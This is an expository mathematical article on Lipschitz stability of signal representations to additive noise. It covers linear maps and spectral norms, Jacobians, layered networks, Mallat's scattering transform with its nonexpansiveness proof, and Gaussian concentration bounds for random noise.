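# Stability to Additive Noise: Lipschitz Bounds on Representations in the Euclidean Metric

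## What does it mean for a representation to be stable to additive noise?

In signal processing and machine learning, a representation is a rule that turns an input, such as an image or a sound recording, into a list of numbers called features. A classifier works from these features instead of the raw pixels or samples. Additive noise is anything added to the input, such as sensor hiss, rounding errors from compression, or a pattern designed to mislead the system. A representation is stable to additive noise if the change in the features is at most a fixed multiple of the size of the noise, so that a small disturbance can cause only a small change.

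In symbols, let x be the clean input, w the noise, and y = x + w what the system receives. Let Φ(x) be the features of x. Stability to additive noise is the inequality

‖Φ(x + w) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ L‖w‖ for every x and every w.

The bars denote the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and L is a single constant that holds for all inputs and all disturbances. The bound depends only on the size of the noise, whether the noise is random or deliberate.

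For example, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. If those numbers run from 0 to 1 and the noise shifts each by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, then ‖w‖ is about 1.52. The features then move by at most about 1.52 if L = 1, or 152 if L = 100.

The distance on the left-hand side matters because many systems use it to compare signals. In *Scattering Representations for Recognition*, Bruna Estrach (2012) measures how different two images or sounds are by ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖, so Φ must capture the right notion of similarity. If Φ is stable, noise of a given size can move a signal's representation only a bounded distance from that of the clean signal.

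Since x + w can be any other input x′, the inequality is a condition on pairs of inputs: ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖. Mathematicians call this Lipschitz continuity, after Rudolf Lipschitz (1832–1903). Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace it to his 1864 study of Fourier series; he later used it to determine when a differential equation has exactly one solution. *Geometric Scattering on Measure Spaces* (2022) uses the phrase "Lipschitz continuity with respect to additive noise" in a section heading, and other authors write "Lipschitz stability to additive noise" to mean the same thing.

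### Why continuity is not enough

Continuity requires the change in the features to shrink to zero as the noise does, but it doesn't set a rate. The square root is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, yet at x = 0 a disturbance of 0.0001 changes the output by 0.01, which is 100 times as large, and a disturbance of 0.00000001 changes it by 0.0001, which is 10,000 times as large. This ratio grows without limit as the disturbance shrinks, so no fixed L covers every case.

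The Lipschitz constant of Φ is the smallest L for which the inequality holds, or equivalently the least upper bound of ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs of distinct inputs. Many papers, however, call any valid L "a" Lipschitz constant. A map whose constant is at most 1 never increases distances and is called nonexpansive, or 1-Lipschitz. Some authors call such maps contractive, while others reserve "contraction" for constants strictly below 1.

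### Linear maps and the spectral norm

Suppose Φ(x) = Ax + b, where A is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. Then Φ(x + w) − Φ(x) = Aw, because the terms Ax and b cancel. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the largest factor by which A can multiply the length of a vector, which is the spectral norm of A and equals its largest singular value.

Take the matrix A with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). It sends w = (w₁, w₂) to (3w₁, 4w₁ + 5w₂), and the squared length of the result is

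9w₁² + (4w₁ + 5w₂)² = 25w₁² + 40w₁w₂ + 25w₂².

For a w of length 1, w₁² + w₂² = 1, so the expression reduces to 25 + 40w₁w₂. Its maximum is 45, when both entries are 1/√2, and its minimum is 5, when they are equal and opposite. The singular values are the square roots of these, √45 ≈ 6.71 and √5 ≈ 2.24, and the Lipschitz constant is the larger one.

To check this on an actual input, let x = (1, 2), whose features are (3, 14). Adding the noise w = (0.1, 0.1) changes the features to (3.3, 14.9). The noise has length 0.141 and moves the features by (0.3, 0.9), a distance of 0.949, so the ratio is 6.71. Noise of the same length along (1, −1) would move them only a third as far. Disturbing either coordinate alone gives a ratio of exactly 5, so testing one coordinate at a time would miss the worst case, in which both coordinates move together.

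### Smooth maps and the Jacobian

A nonlinear map amplifies noise by different amounts at different inputs. If Φ is differentiable, it behaves like a linear map close to a point x. The matrix of that linear map is the Jacobian J(x), which contains the partial derivatives of each feature with respect to each input entry. The spectral norm of J(x) is the largest factor by which Φ can amplify very small noise at x.

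On a convex domain, one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points, the Lipschitz constant is the least upper bound of the Jacobian's spectral norm, which need not be attained at any point. Along the segment from x to x′, each small step changes the features by at most this bound times the length of the step, and the step lengths add up to ‖x − x′‖. No smaller constant works, because a very short step from a point, in the direction the Jacobian stretches most, changes the features by an amount whose ratio to the step length is arbitrarily close to the Jacobian norm there. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, state the result for maps with a single output, where the Jacobian is just the gradient.

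If the domain is not convex, a bounded gradient does not guarantee a Lipschitz bound. Consider a flat ring with inner radius 1 and outer radius 2, cut along one radius, and let Φ be the angle of a point around the ring, measured from the cut. The gradient of Φ has length at most 1 everywhere. But two points on opposite sides of the cut can be arbitrarily close while their angles differ by nearly 2π, so Φ has no finite Lipschitz constant. The segment between them leaves the domain, so the argument by small steps along it fails. For images, the natural domain is the set of all arrays with entries between 0 and 1, which is convex, so this problem does not arise.

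The Jacobian gives the Lipschitz constants of common one-variable functions. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, so its constant is 1/4. Luo and colleagues point out that earlier literature reported a constant of 1. This is a valid upper bound, but it is four times larger than necessary.

### Layers: constants multiply

Neural networks apply simple maps one after another, and a short argument covers the whole chain. Let f have constant L₁ and let g, which acts on the output of f, have constant L₂. Then

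‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L₂‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂L₁‖x − x′‖.

The Lipschitz constant of the composite is at most the product L₂L₁, and repeating the same step gives a bound for any number of layers. This bound is often loose.

Most layers consist of a linear map followed by a simple function, the activation, that acts on each entry separately. The spectral norm takes care of the linear part, a convolution included, since convolution is also multiplication by a (large, structured) matrix. The commonest activation is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. Compare its values at two numbers a and b:

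- If both are positive, their difference is unchanged.
- If both are negative, the outputs are both zero and the difference vanishes.
- If a is positive and b negative, the outputs differ by a, which is less than a − b.

The ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers. When it is applied to each entry of two vectors, each squared difference stays the same or shrinks, and so does their sum, so the ReLU is 1-Lipschitz. The absolute value is also 1-Lipschitz because ||a| − |b|| ≤ |a − b|, which also holds for the modulus of complex numbers. Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, use this fact and nonexpansive filters to show that the scattering transform, a network with fixed filters, is nonexpansive at any depth.

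A bound in *Covariance Scattering Transforms* (2025) shows how much the per-layer constant matters. Each layer applies a filter of norm at most B and then a nonexpansive function, so a perturbation δ of the input grows to at most Bˡ‖δ‖ after l layers. The bound is ‖δ‖ at any depth if B = 1, but reaches 1,024‖δ‖ after ten layers if B = 2.

An unnecessarily large Lipschitz constant can also make a stability condition too strict. In *Discrete Deep Feature Extraction*, Wiatowski, Tschannen and colleagues (2016) prove that a broad class of convolutional networks is 1-Lipschitz if every layer satisfies B ≤ 1 and BR²L² ≤ 1. Here B limits the filters' squared amplification, and L and R are the Lipschitz constants of the activation and of the pooling step, which shortens the signal. Their signals are complex-valued, and they list L = 2 for the ReLU applied separately to the real and imaginary parts,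 but the entry-by-entry argument above gives L = 1. The theorem is correct with either value, but when R = 1, using L = 2 requires B ≤ 1/4, which makes the filters half as strong as L = 1 would allow.

Many modern networks also contain skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The Lipschitz constant of a sum is at most the sum of the Lipschitz constants, so if a layer f has constant L, then x + f(x) has constant at most 1 + L. A stack of such blocks is therefore not necessarily nonexpansive, even when every f is.

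### Global and local constants

So far L has had to serve for all pairs of inputs. This is the global Lipschitz constant. A local Lipschitz constant covers only pairs within a stated region, for instance a ball around one image, and it can be much smaller. Suppose that a ReLU follows the matrix A from before. The ReLU zeroes whichever entries of Ax are negative, and so deletes the corresponding rows of the Jacobian. The input plane falls into four regions:

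| Positive entries of Ax | Example input | Rows of the Jacobian | Local constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | (1, 1) | (3, 0), (4, 5) | 6.71 |
| second only | (−1, 2) | (0, 0), (4, 5) | 6.40 |
| first only | (1, −2) | (3, 0), (0, 0) | 3 |
| neither | (−1, −1) | (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0 |

The global constant is 6.71, the largest of the four. But every point within 0.93 of (1, −2) lies in the region with constant 3, so at that input, noise shorter than 0.93 moves the features by at most three times its length. Longer noise may move x + w into another region, so the local bound is not guaranteed to hold.

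Some maps have local Lipschitz constants but no global one. The function x² has slope 2x, so its constant on the interval from −R to R is 2R, and it has no finite constant over the whole line. Dot-product self-attention, the core operation of transformer language models, is similar. It mixes the vectors of a sequence with weights that depend on products between those vectors. Luo and colleagues collect several local bounds for it and report, citing earlier work by Kim and others, that it is not globally Lipschitz.

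### Finite is not the same as small

A stability bound is useful only if the Lipschitz constant L is finite and small enough. Showing that L is finite is usually easy. Brau and colleagues note that every feed-forward network made of standard layers is Lipschitz, with attention as the exception. A trained network therefore has some finite constant, but nobody knows its value, and the easy estimate, the product of the layers' constants, tends to be large.

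Knowing only that a network is Lipschitz therefore tells us very little. Suppose the features of images of different objects typically lie about 10 apart, and the noise has length 1.52, as in the example at the beginning. If we know only that L ≤ 1,000, the features might move by as much as 1,520, so the bound doesn't rule out confusing one object with another. If L = 1, they move by at most 1.52, well short of the gap. We have to compare this movement with the spread of the features, because dividing every feature by 1,000 also divides L by 1,000 but makes the objects no easier to tell apart.

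The gap between the two questions is widest for attention. The survey by Luo and colleagues includes a local bound from Hu and others that contains the factor n(n + 1) for a sequence of n vectors, multiplied by the square of the sum of the input's norm and the ball's radius. For 100 vectors, a norm and radius that sum to 10, and weight matrices of spectral norm 1, the bound is about two million. The true constant may be far lower, but we can't conclude that from this bound.

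### Scores, not labels

When inputs range over the whole space, a classifier's final output, a label such as "cat" or "dog", cannot be a Lipschitz function of the input unless every input gets the same label. If the two labels are coded as 0 and 1, then two images at distance d on opposite sides of the boundary have outputs that differ by 1, so the ratio of output change to input change is 1/d. Since d can be arbitrarily small, no finite L bounds this ratio.

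The bound applies to the scores that a classifier computes for each class before it picks the class with the highest score. The scores form a vector of features that can change gradually, and only the final choice of class is discontinuous. Brau and colleagues therefore use "Lipschitz classifier" as shorthand for a classifier whose score function is Lipschitz. The bound can also apply to probabilities, which are usually computed from the scores with the softmax function. The softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so scores with constant L give probabilities with constant at most L/2.

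## Why was this stability required of signal representations, and which ones have it?

The Euclidean distance between raw pixels is a poor guide to whether two images show the same thing. If a thin pen stroke moves sideways by more than its width, it no longer overlaps its old position, and the pixel distance is the same whether it has moved three pixels or thirty. In the early 2010s, Stéphane Mallat and Joan Bruna looked for representations whose distances match similarity better. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2012) and Mallat's work with Bruna set out four requirements, including stability to additive noise with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

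### The four requirements

The features Φ(x) should not change when the signal x moves. If x_c(u) = x(u − c) is the signal shifted by c, where u is a position in an image or a moment in a sound, then translation invariance means that Φ(x_c) = Φ(x) for every c. This rules out raw pixels and almost every other linear map. A linear feature with the same value on all shifted copies of a signal must weight every position equally, so it can only be a multiple of the signal's sum. A useful invariant representation is therefore nonlinear, and its Lipschitz constant is not simply the spectral norm of a matrix.

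The features should also change little under a slight warp. A deformation moves the content at each position by its own displacement τ(u), which gives x_τ(u) = x(u − τ(u)). Bruna and Mallat measure its strength by |∇τ(u)|, the rate at which the displacement varies from place to place, and require

‖Φ(x_τ) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C‖x‖ sup|∇τ(u)|

for some constant C, where "sup" means the least upper bound over all positions. Mallat's version adds a term for the second derivatives of τ. A 1% stretch has |∇τ| = 0.01, so it may move the features by at most 0.01C‖x‖. A pure translation has a gradient of zero, so this condition implies translation invariance. Bruna and Mallat don't ask for full invariance to deformation, because a large enough deformation turns a 1 into a 7, and the features could then no longer separate the two digits.

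A representation that discards nearly everything easily meets both conditions. Setting Φ(x) = 0 for every x satisfies them, and averaging a signal over a very wide window nearly does. Mallat therefore also requires that Φ keep high-frequency information, the fine detail such as edges and texture that distinguishes one type of signal from another.

The remaining requirement is that Φ be nonexpansive: ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖. It excludes features that multiply signal values together, because these grow too fast, and features that depend on an abrupt choice. It also extends the deformation bound to signals that are not exact warps of each other. If y is a warped copy of x plus a remainder w, the triangle inequality gives

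‖Φ(x_τ + w) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ ‖w‖ + C‖x‖ sup|∇τ(u)|.

Two people's handwritten 3s, for example, differ by a warp and also by blots and scanner noise. The term ‖w‖ accounts for any difference that remains after the warp.

### The Fourier modulus

The Fourier transform x̂ describes a signal as a sum of pure waves. At each frequency ω, x̂(ω) is a complex number whose modulus is the wave's strength and whose phase gives its position. Moving the signal by c multiplies x̂(ω) by e^(−icω), which changes only the phase. The Fourier modulus |x̂| is therefore translation invariant.

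It is also nonexpansive. Applying the reverse triangle inequality, ||a| − |b|| ≤ |a − b|, at every frequency, squaring and summing gives

‖|x̂| − |ŷ|‖ ≤ ‖x̂ − ŷ‖ = ‖x − y‖.

The equality is Plancherel's theorem, by which the Fourier transform, suitably scaled, preserves Euclidean length. Adding noise of any kind therefore changes the Fourier modulus by at most the Euclidean length of the noise.

The Fourier modulus is unstable to deformations at high frequencies. Mallat considers a wave of frequency ξ inside a smooth envelope. A dilation by the factor 1 − s moves its frequency to (1 − s)ξ, so the same relative stretch shifts high frequencies further than low ones. Suppose a short tone at 8,000 hertz has its energy spread over frequencies in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 hertz. Playing it 1% faster moves the centre to 8,080 hertz, eight standard deviations away, so the two spectra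 hardly overlap. The Fourier modulus changes by about 1.41‖x‖, and since |s| = 0.01, C must be at least 141. An 80-hertz tone with the same spread moves by only 0.8 hertz, and its Fourier modulus changes by about 0.04‖x‖.

At 80,000 hertz, a dilation of 0.1% produces the same 80-hertz shift, which raises the minimum C to 1,410. Higher frequencies raise it without limit. Morgenshtern (2019), in *Lecture 21*, argues more generally that once the shift is large compared with the spread of the spectrum, the change in the features is comparable to ‖x‖, however small the dilation. A nonexpansive representation can change this much because the faster tone is also far from the original in Euclidean distance.

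The Fourier modulus also loses too much information. Bruna and Mallat point out that a click and a chirp (a tone whose pitch rises steadily) have the same flat modulus.

### Alignment to the highest peak

Another way to remove a signal's position is to shift every signal to a standard position, for instance by placing its highest peak at zero. If a(x) is the location of that peak, the representation is Φ(x)(u) = x(u + a(x)). It is translation invariant and preserves everything about the signal except its position.

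This representation is no more stable to deformation than the Fourier modulus. Alignment only translates each signal, so it leaves the Fourier modulus unchanged. Since the Fourier modulus is nonexpansive, the distance between two aligned signals is at least the distance between their Fourier moduli, up to a fixed factor set by the transform's scaling. Bruna and Mallat prove this bound for any choice of anchor point, so every method of alignment is unstable in the dilation example above.

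Aligning to the highest peak also fails under noise. Consider eight samples arranged in a ring, numbered 0 to 7, with a peak of height 1 at position 0, a peak of 0.99 at position 3 and zeros elsewhere. The signal is already aligned. Now add noise of 0.02 at position 3. That peak becomes the higher one, at 1.01, and alignment rotates the ring by three places:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
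|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features without noise | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Features with noise | 1.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The noise has length 0.02, but the features move by 1.41, about 70 times as far. If the second peak is 0.9999 high, noise of length 0.0002 has the same effect, and the ratio is about 7,000. As the peaks get closer in height, the noise needed to cause this jump shrinks to zero but the jump stays the same size, so the representation is not even continuous near a tie.

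### The power spectrum and the bispectrum

The power spectrum is the squared Fourier modulus, |x̂(ω)|². The bispectrum multiplies three Fourier coefficients:

B(ω₁, ω₂) = x̂(ω₁) x̂(ω₂) x̂(ω₁ + ω₂)*,

where the star denotes the complex conjugate. A translation multiplies the first two factors by e^(−icω₁) and e^(−icω₂) and the third by e^(ic(ω₁ + ω₂)), and the three cancel. The bispectrum is thus translation invariant, and unlike the power spectrum it retains some information about how the phases of different waves relate.

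Neither has a global Lipschitz constant. If we multiply a signal x by t, its power spectrum grows by t² and its bispectrum by t³. Comparing tx with the zero signal, whose features are all zero, gives

‖Φ(tx) − Φ(0)‖ / ‖tx − 0‖ = tᵏ⁻¹ ‖Φ(x)‖ / ‖x‖,

with k = 2 for the power spectrum and k = 3 for the bispectrum. Doubling the volume of a sound doubles this ratio in the first case and quadruples it in the second, so no fixed L works for all signals.

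Like x², both are Lipschitz on bounded sets of finite signals. For the power spectrum, the Lipschitz constant on signals of Euclidean norm at most R is at most 2R, because none of their Fourier coefficients exceeds R in modulus. Taking the square root of each entry removes the dependence on R, but it produces the Fourier modulus, which is unstable under dilation.

Balan, Singh and Zou (2017), in *Lipschitz Properties for Deep Convolutional Networks*, face the same problem in networks that use the squared modulus as their activation. They obtain a finite constant by limiting the inputs to absolute values of at most R and making the filters weaker as R grows. For R = 1, as with ordinary pixel values, the absolute values of each filter's entries must sum to at most 1/2. For R = 100, the limit is 1/200. For inputs with no natural limit, they suggest first applying R·tanh, which maps every value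 into the range from −R to R.

### How the scattering transform works

Mallat's construction starts with wavelets, which are short wave packets. A wavelet transform compares the signal x at every position with copies of one wavelet at many scales and, for images, several orientations. It does this by computing the convolution x ⋆ ψ_λ for each copy ψ_λ, where λ labels the scale and orientation.

High-frequency wavelets respond to wide bands of frequencies, which solves the dilation problem. If the centre frequencies of neighbouring wavelets differ by a factor of 2^(1/8), the coarsest spacing that Mallat describes as typical for audio, the next wavelet above one at 8,000 hertz is centred about 720 hertz higher. A shift of 80 hertz therefore changes the responses only modestly.

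The transform also includes a low-pass filter φ, which averages over windows of width 2ᴶ and captures the low frequencies that the wavelets miss. Mallat chooses the filters so that their squared gains sum to 1 at every frequency. By Plancherel's theorem, the collection Wx of filtered signals then has the same Euclidean norm as x. Since W is linear, ‖Wx − Wy‖ = ‖W(x − y)‖ = ‖x − y‖.

The Morlet wavelets in Bruna and Mallat's classification experiments meet a weaker condition. Their squared gains sum to between 0.75 and 1, so the wavelet transform may lose up to a quarter of the signal's energy (its squared length). The transform is still nonexpansive, because the noise bound depends only on the upper limit.

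Wavelet coefficients shift with the signal, and averaging them over all positions gives zero because each wavelet has a mean of zero. Getting a nonzero average therefore requires applying a nonlinear step M first. Mallat shows that if M is nonexpansive and commutes with deformations, its output at each position depends only on the input at that position. If M also preserves the norm, it can change only the phase of each coefficient. The identity meets these conditions but leaves the average at zero. Mallat chooses the modulus, which removes the phase and is 1-Lipschitz.

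Averaging |x ⋆ ψ_λ| with φ gives features that barely respond to shifts much smaller than 2ᴶ, but it also removes detail from |x ⋆ ψ_λ|. To recover this detail, a second layer applies wavelets to the unaveraged |x ⋆ ψ_λ|, takes the modulus to get ||x ⋆ ψ_λ₁| ⋆ ψ_λ₂|, and averages the result. Further layers repeat these steps. The features are the averaged outputs of all the layers, including x ⋆ φ, the average of the signal itself.

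### The proof that scattering is nonexpansive

For two signals x and y, let d_m be the distance between the signals they send into layer m, stacked into one vector for each, so that d₀ = ‖x − y‖. Let e_m be the distance between the averaged features that layer m outputs for x and for y.

Each layer applies W and then the modulus. The averaged part becomes output and the rest enters the next layer. Since both operations are nonexpansive,

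e_m² + d_{m+1}² ≤ d_m².

Rearranging gives e_m² ≤ d_m² − d_{m+1}². When we add these inequalities for layers 0 to M, the intermediate terms cancel:

e₀² + e₁² + … + e_M² ≤ d₀² − d_{M+1}² ≤ ‖x − y‖².

The left-hand side is the squared distance between the complete feature vectors, so the scattering transform is nonexpansive at any depth. Mallat gives this argument for infinitely many layers.

A scattering network outputs features at every layer, so multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants would not give a tight enough bound. That method bounds each layer's output separately by ‖x − y‖, so the combined bound for ten layers of output would be √10‖x − y‖, or about 3.2 times the size of the noise. The proof avoids this factor because any part of the difference that a layer outputs is not passed to the next layer.

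A miniature version of the transform maps a signal with two samples (a, b) to two features: the scaled sum (a + b)/√2 and the modulus of the scaled difference, |a − b|/√2. The signal (3, 1) and its shifted copy (1, 3) both have features (2.83, 1.41). Adding 0.1 to the first sample of (3, 1) moves each feature by about 0.071, a total distance of exactly 0.1. The features also have the same Euclidean norm as the signal, √10.

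The example also shows how the transform can preserve length yet give two different signals the same features, which Morgenshtern raises as an apparent contradiction. The difference between (3, 1) and (1, 3) is (2, −2), which has length 2.83, and the features of (2, −2) have the same length. But (3, 1) and (1, 3) have identical features. This is possible because the transform is nonlinear, so the difference between the features of two signals need not equal the features of their difference.

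### How much information reaches the features

Nonexpansiveness alone would allow the features to shrink to almost nothing. Mallat proves that for suitable wavelets the full scattering transform preserves length, so that ‖S(x)‖ = ‖x‖. Its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1, because comparing any nonzero signal with the zero signal gives a ratio of 1. Preserving length doesn't guarantee that the features of different signals stay apart, which would require a lower bound on the distances between them.

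Bruna and Mallat measured how the energy of Caltech-101 photographs is distributed, after setting each image's mean to zero and its norm to 1. The table gives the percentage of the energy in the averaged outputs after zero, one, two and three wavelet-modulus steps.

| Window width (pixels) | No steps | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95.1 | 4.86 | – | – |
| 8 | 76.29 | 21.92 | 1.54 | 0.02 |
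| 32 | 44.6 | 45.26 | 8.9 | 0.61 |
| 128 | 0 | 73.37 | 21.98 | 3.56 |

With a window of 128 pixels, simple averaging retains none of the energy, which all appears in the later outputs. Bruna and Mallat write that the energy falls below 1% from the third step onwards, but their figures support this only for windows up to 32 pixels. Stopping after two steps, as they do in their classification experiments, loses some information but doesn't affect the noise bound, since it only drops non-negative terms from the sum.

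Widening the window improves translation invariance. Mallat proves that as the window grows, the distance between the features of a signal and those of its shifted copy tends to zero, and the distance between the features of any two signals never increases. A wider window therefore can't make the noise bound worse, but it can bring different classes closer together.

Bruna and Mallat (2011), in *Classification with Invariant Scattering Representations*, balanced these effects on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by testing several widths, and found that 8 pixels worked best. With 300 training images, a simple classifier on scattering features had an error rate of 5.93%, compared with 7.18% for a trained convolutional network. With all 60,000 images, the trained network did better, at 0.53% against 0.74%. These results show that features meeting the bound can keep enough information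 to recognise digits, though the tests didn't measure resistance to noise.

### Why every stage must be nonexpansive

A network could have a small overall constant even if one layer amplified its input and a later layer shrank it again. Mallat nevertheless makes every stage nonexpansive, and his deformation theorem depends on this. For a network whose features come from m layers, he bounds the change in the features by

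C m‖x‖ K(τ),

where K(τ) measures the deformation. It combines the largest displacement divided by the window width, the gradient of τ with a logarithmic factor, and the second derivatives of τ.

The factor m comes from adding up one small error per layer. Warping a signal and then applying the wavelets gives almost the same result as applying the wavelets and then warping, and the small difference passes through all the remaining layers. If those layers are nonexpansive, the difference cannot grow, so m layers contribute at most m times the error of one. If they amplified their input, an early error could grow at every layer.

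The constant in the noise bound is known to be 1. For deformations, Mallat proves that a finite constant C exists but does not give its value.

### General convolutional networks

Scattering uses fixed wavelets, while most convolutional networks learn their filters from data. Balan and colleagues extend the bound to filters that may amplify their input. Let B_m be the largest total squared gain of the filters in layer m, including the filter that produces the output. For a network with n such layers and 1-Lipschitz activations, they prove that the Lipschitz constant is at most

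√(B₁ · max(1, B₂) · … · max(1, B_n)).

In every layer after the first, the theorem replaces any B_m below 1 with 1, because a later layer cannot shrink features that the network has already output. Suppose that B₁ = 1, B₂ = 4 and B₃ = 1/4. The theorem gives a Lipschitz bound of √4 = 2, since the second layer can output features that change by twice as much as the input, and the third layer has no effect on them. Multiplying the three numbers without the replacement would give 1, which would wrongly imply that the network is nonexpansive.

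Balan and colleagues also cover layers that merge several filtered signals into one. Taking the largest absolute value at each position, as in max pooling, does not increase the Lipschitz bound, but summing the absolute values of four signals can double it.

Zou, Balan and Singh (2019), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, tighten the bound by recording, for each layer, the largest squared gain from its input to the output features, to the next layer, and to both together. A linear programme then computes the Lipschitz bound that these gains imply. The bound is optimal for large classes of scattering networks. It also holds for the trained image classifiers AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but is very loose, at about a thousand times the numerical estimates of their local Lipschitz constants.

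### Convolutional kernel networks

In *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations*, Bietti and Mairal (2017) split a learned model into a representation Φ, which doesn't depend on the training data, and a predictor f, which is trained on Φ's features. Each layer of Φ cuts the signal into small patches, maps every patch to a vector in a possibly infinite-dimensional space, and averages neighbouring vectors. A function called a kernel defines the map by specifying the inner product between the vectors of any two patches.

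The predictor is linear in these features, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖.

If Φ is nonexpansive, the norm ‖f‖ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the prediction. Training can keep this norm small, which limits how much the learned part of the model can amplify noise. Bietti and Mairal show that the same norm also limits the complexity of the model, which helps to control how well it generalises to new data.

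Bietti and Mairal prove a deformation bound similar to Mallat's and show how it depends on the architecture. For images, the deformation constant grows with the cube of the patch width, measured relative to the resolution of the previous layer. Widening the patches from 3 to 5 pixels multiplies this factor by about 4.6, so they recommend small patches and many layers.

Their kernel framework includes a class of convolutional networks with smooth activations. In ordinary ReLU networks, a fixed representation cannot always be separated from a learned predictor. Their stability results for these networks depend on the product of the layers' spectral norms.

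### Graphs and other domains

The noise proof requires only a nonexpansive linear transform and a 1-Lipschitz activation, so it applies beyond signals on a line or grid to signals on graphs, such as measurements at the nodes of a network. Earlier researchers built scattering transforms for undirected graphs and smooth curved surfaces. *Geometric Scattering on Measure Spaces* unifies these cases and adds directed graphs, signed graphs and surfaces with boundaries. Translation has no general meaning on such domains, so other symmetries replace it, such as renumbering the nodes of a graph.

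The wavelets in this framework come from diffusion, which smooths a signal by spreading its values to nearby points. Let H be one unit of diffusion, and let I be the operator that leaves the signal unchanged. The filters I − H, H − H², H² − H⁴ and so on each capture the detail that disappears between two diffusion times. A final filter, H^(2ᴶ), keeps what remains after the longest diffusion.

A short calculation shows that this transform is nonexpansive. H multiplies each basic pattern of the graph, the analogue of a pure wave, by a number h between 0 and 1. For J = 2 the four filters multiply the pattern by

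1 − h, h − h², h² − h⁴ and h⁴.

These gains are non-negative and add up to 1, so none of them exceeds 1. Squaring therefore cannot make them larger, and the sum of their squares is at most 1.

Unlike Mallat's wavelets, these filters don't generally preserve length. For h = 1/2, the gains are 0.5, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.0625. Their squares add up to about 0.35, so the first layer retains only about 35% of the energy in that pattern. The noise bound still holds, but partly because the transform shrinks the signal along with the noise.

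## What does a Lipschitz bound guarantee when noise is added?

The bound L‖w‖ covers the worst possible noise of a given length. For random noise, it is usually much larger than the actual change in the representation, because random noise rarely points in the direction that the representation amplifies most. Bounds that account for the randomness are much smaller, but they hold only on average or with high probability.

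The usual model is Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each entry of the input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, for example, is a list of d = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. If σ = 0.1, the average squared length of the noise is σ²d = 30.72, so its typical length is √30.72, or about 5.54. The standard deviation of the length is only about 0.07, and almost every sample falls between 5.3 and 5.8. With L = 1, the worst-case bound therefore allows the features to move by about 5.54.

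### The average change in the features

Squaring the worst-case bound and averaging over the noise gives

E‖Φ(x + w) − Φ(x)‖² ≤ L² E‖w‖² = L²σ²d,

where E denotes the average. The Fourier transform reaches this bound with L = 1, because it preserves distances.

Most representations move less. For small noise, the change in the features is approximately Jw, where J is the Jacobian at x. The squared length of Jw contains terms in w₁², w₂² and so on, and cross terms such as w₁w₂. The cross terms average to zero because the entries of the noise are independent, while each squared entry averages to σ². This leaves

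E‖Jw‖² = σ²‖J‖²_F,

where ‖J‖²_F is the sum of the squared entries of J.

For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) from the first section, the squared entries sum to 9 + 16 + 25 = 50, so the mean-square change is 50σ². The general bound gives 45 × 2 × σ² = 90σ². The sum of the squared entries always equals the sum of the squared singular values, which here are 45 and 5. The general bound is larger because it replaces the 5 with another 45, as if the matrix amplified every direction by √45.

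The difference is far larger when a representation has few features. A Jacobian with k rows has at most k nonzero singular values, each at most L, so ‖J‖²_F ≤ kL². If a classifier computes 10 scores from 3,072 numbers, the first-order mean-square change is at most 10L²σ², compared with 3,072L²σ² in the general bound. With L = 1 and σ = 0.1, the root-mean-square change is at most 0.32 instead of 5.54. To first order, only the noise in at most 10 independent directions changes the scores, and most of the noise lies outside those directions.

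This calculation assumes that the Jacobian stays nearly constant between x and x + w. Noise of length 5.54 may well carry the input into regions where a network has a very different Jacobian. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality, which Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, cover in their chapter on Gaussian analysis, avoids the assumption. It bounds the variance of a single feature by σ² times the average squared length of its gradient, taken over the noisy inputs. Adding up k features gives

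E‖Φ(x + w) − m‖² ≤ σ² E‖J(x + w)‖²_F ≤ kL²σ²,

where m is the mean of Φ(x + w). The factor is k again, and the inequality holds for any amount of noise. However, it measures the deviation from the noisy mean m, which may differ from the clean value Φ(x).

### How far one feature strays from its mean

An average doesn't show how often large deviations occur. For a single feature f with Lipschitz constant L, Gaussian concentration gives a bound on their probability:

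P(|f(x + w) − E f(x + w)| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2L²σ²)).

With L = 1 and σ = 0.1, the bound falls quickly as t grows:

| Deviation t from the noisy mean | Probability of a larger deviation, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 2.2% |
| 0.4 | 0.07% |
| 0.5 | 0.0007% |

The factor of 2 disappears from the bound if only decreases matter, as with the score of the correct class. *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022) states the inequality in this one-sided form.

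The dimension d doesn't appear in the bound. A linear feature a·x, where a is a vector of length L, illustrates why. Noise w changes the feature by a·w, which is a sum of independent Gaussian numbers with total variance σ²(a₁² + … + a_d²) = L²σ². Adding pixels increases the length of the noise vector, but its component along a keeps the same standard deviation.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends this to nonlinear features. Let G(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If a set A contains at least half of the noisy inputs, then at least a fraction G(r/σ) of them lie within distance r of A.

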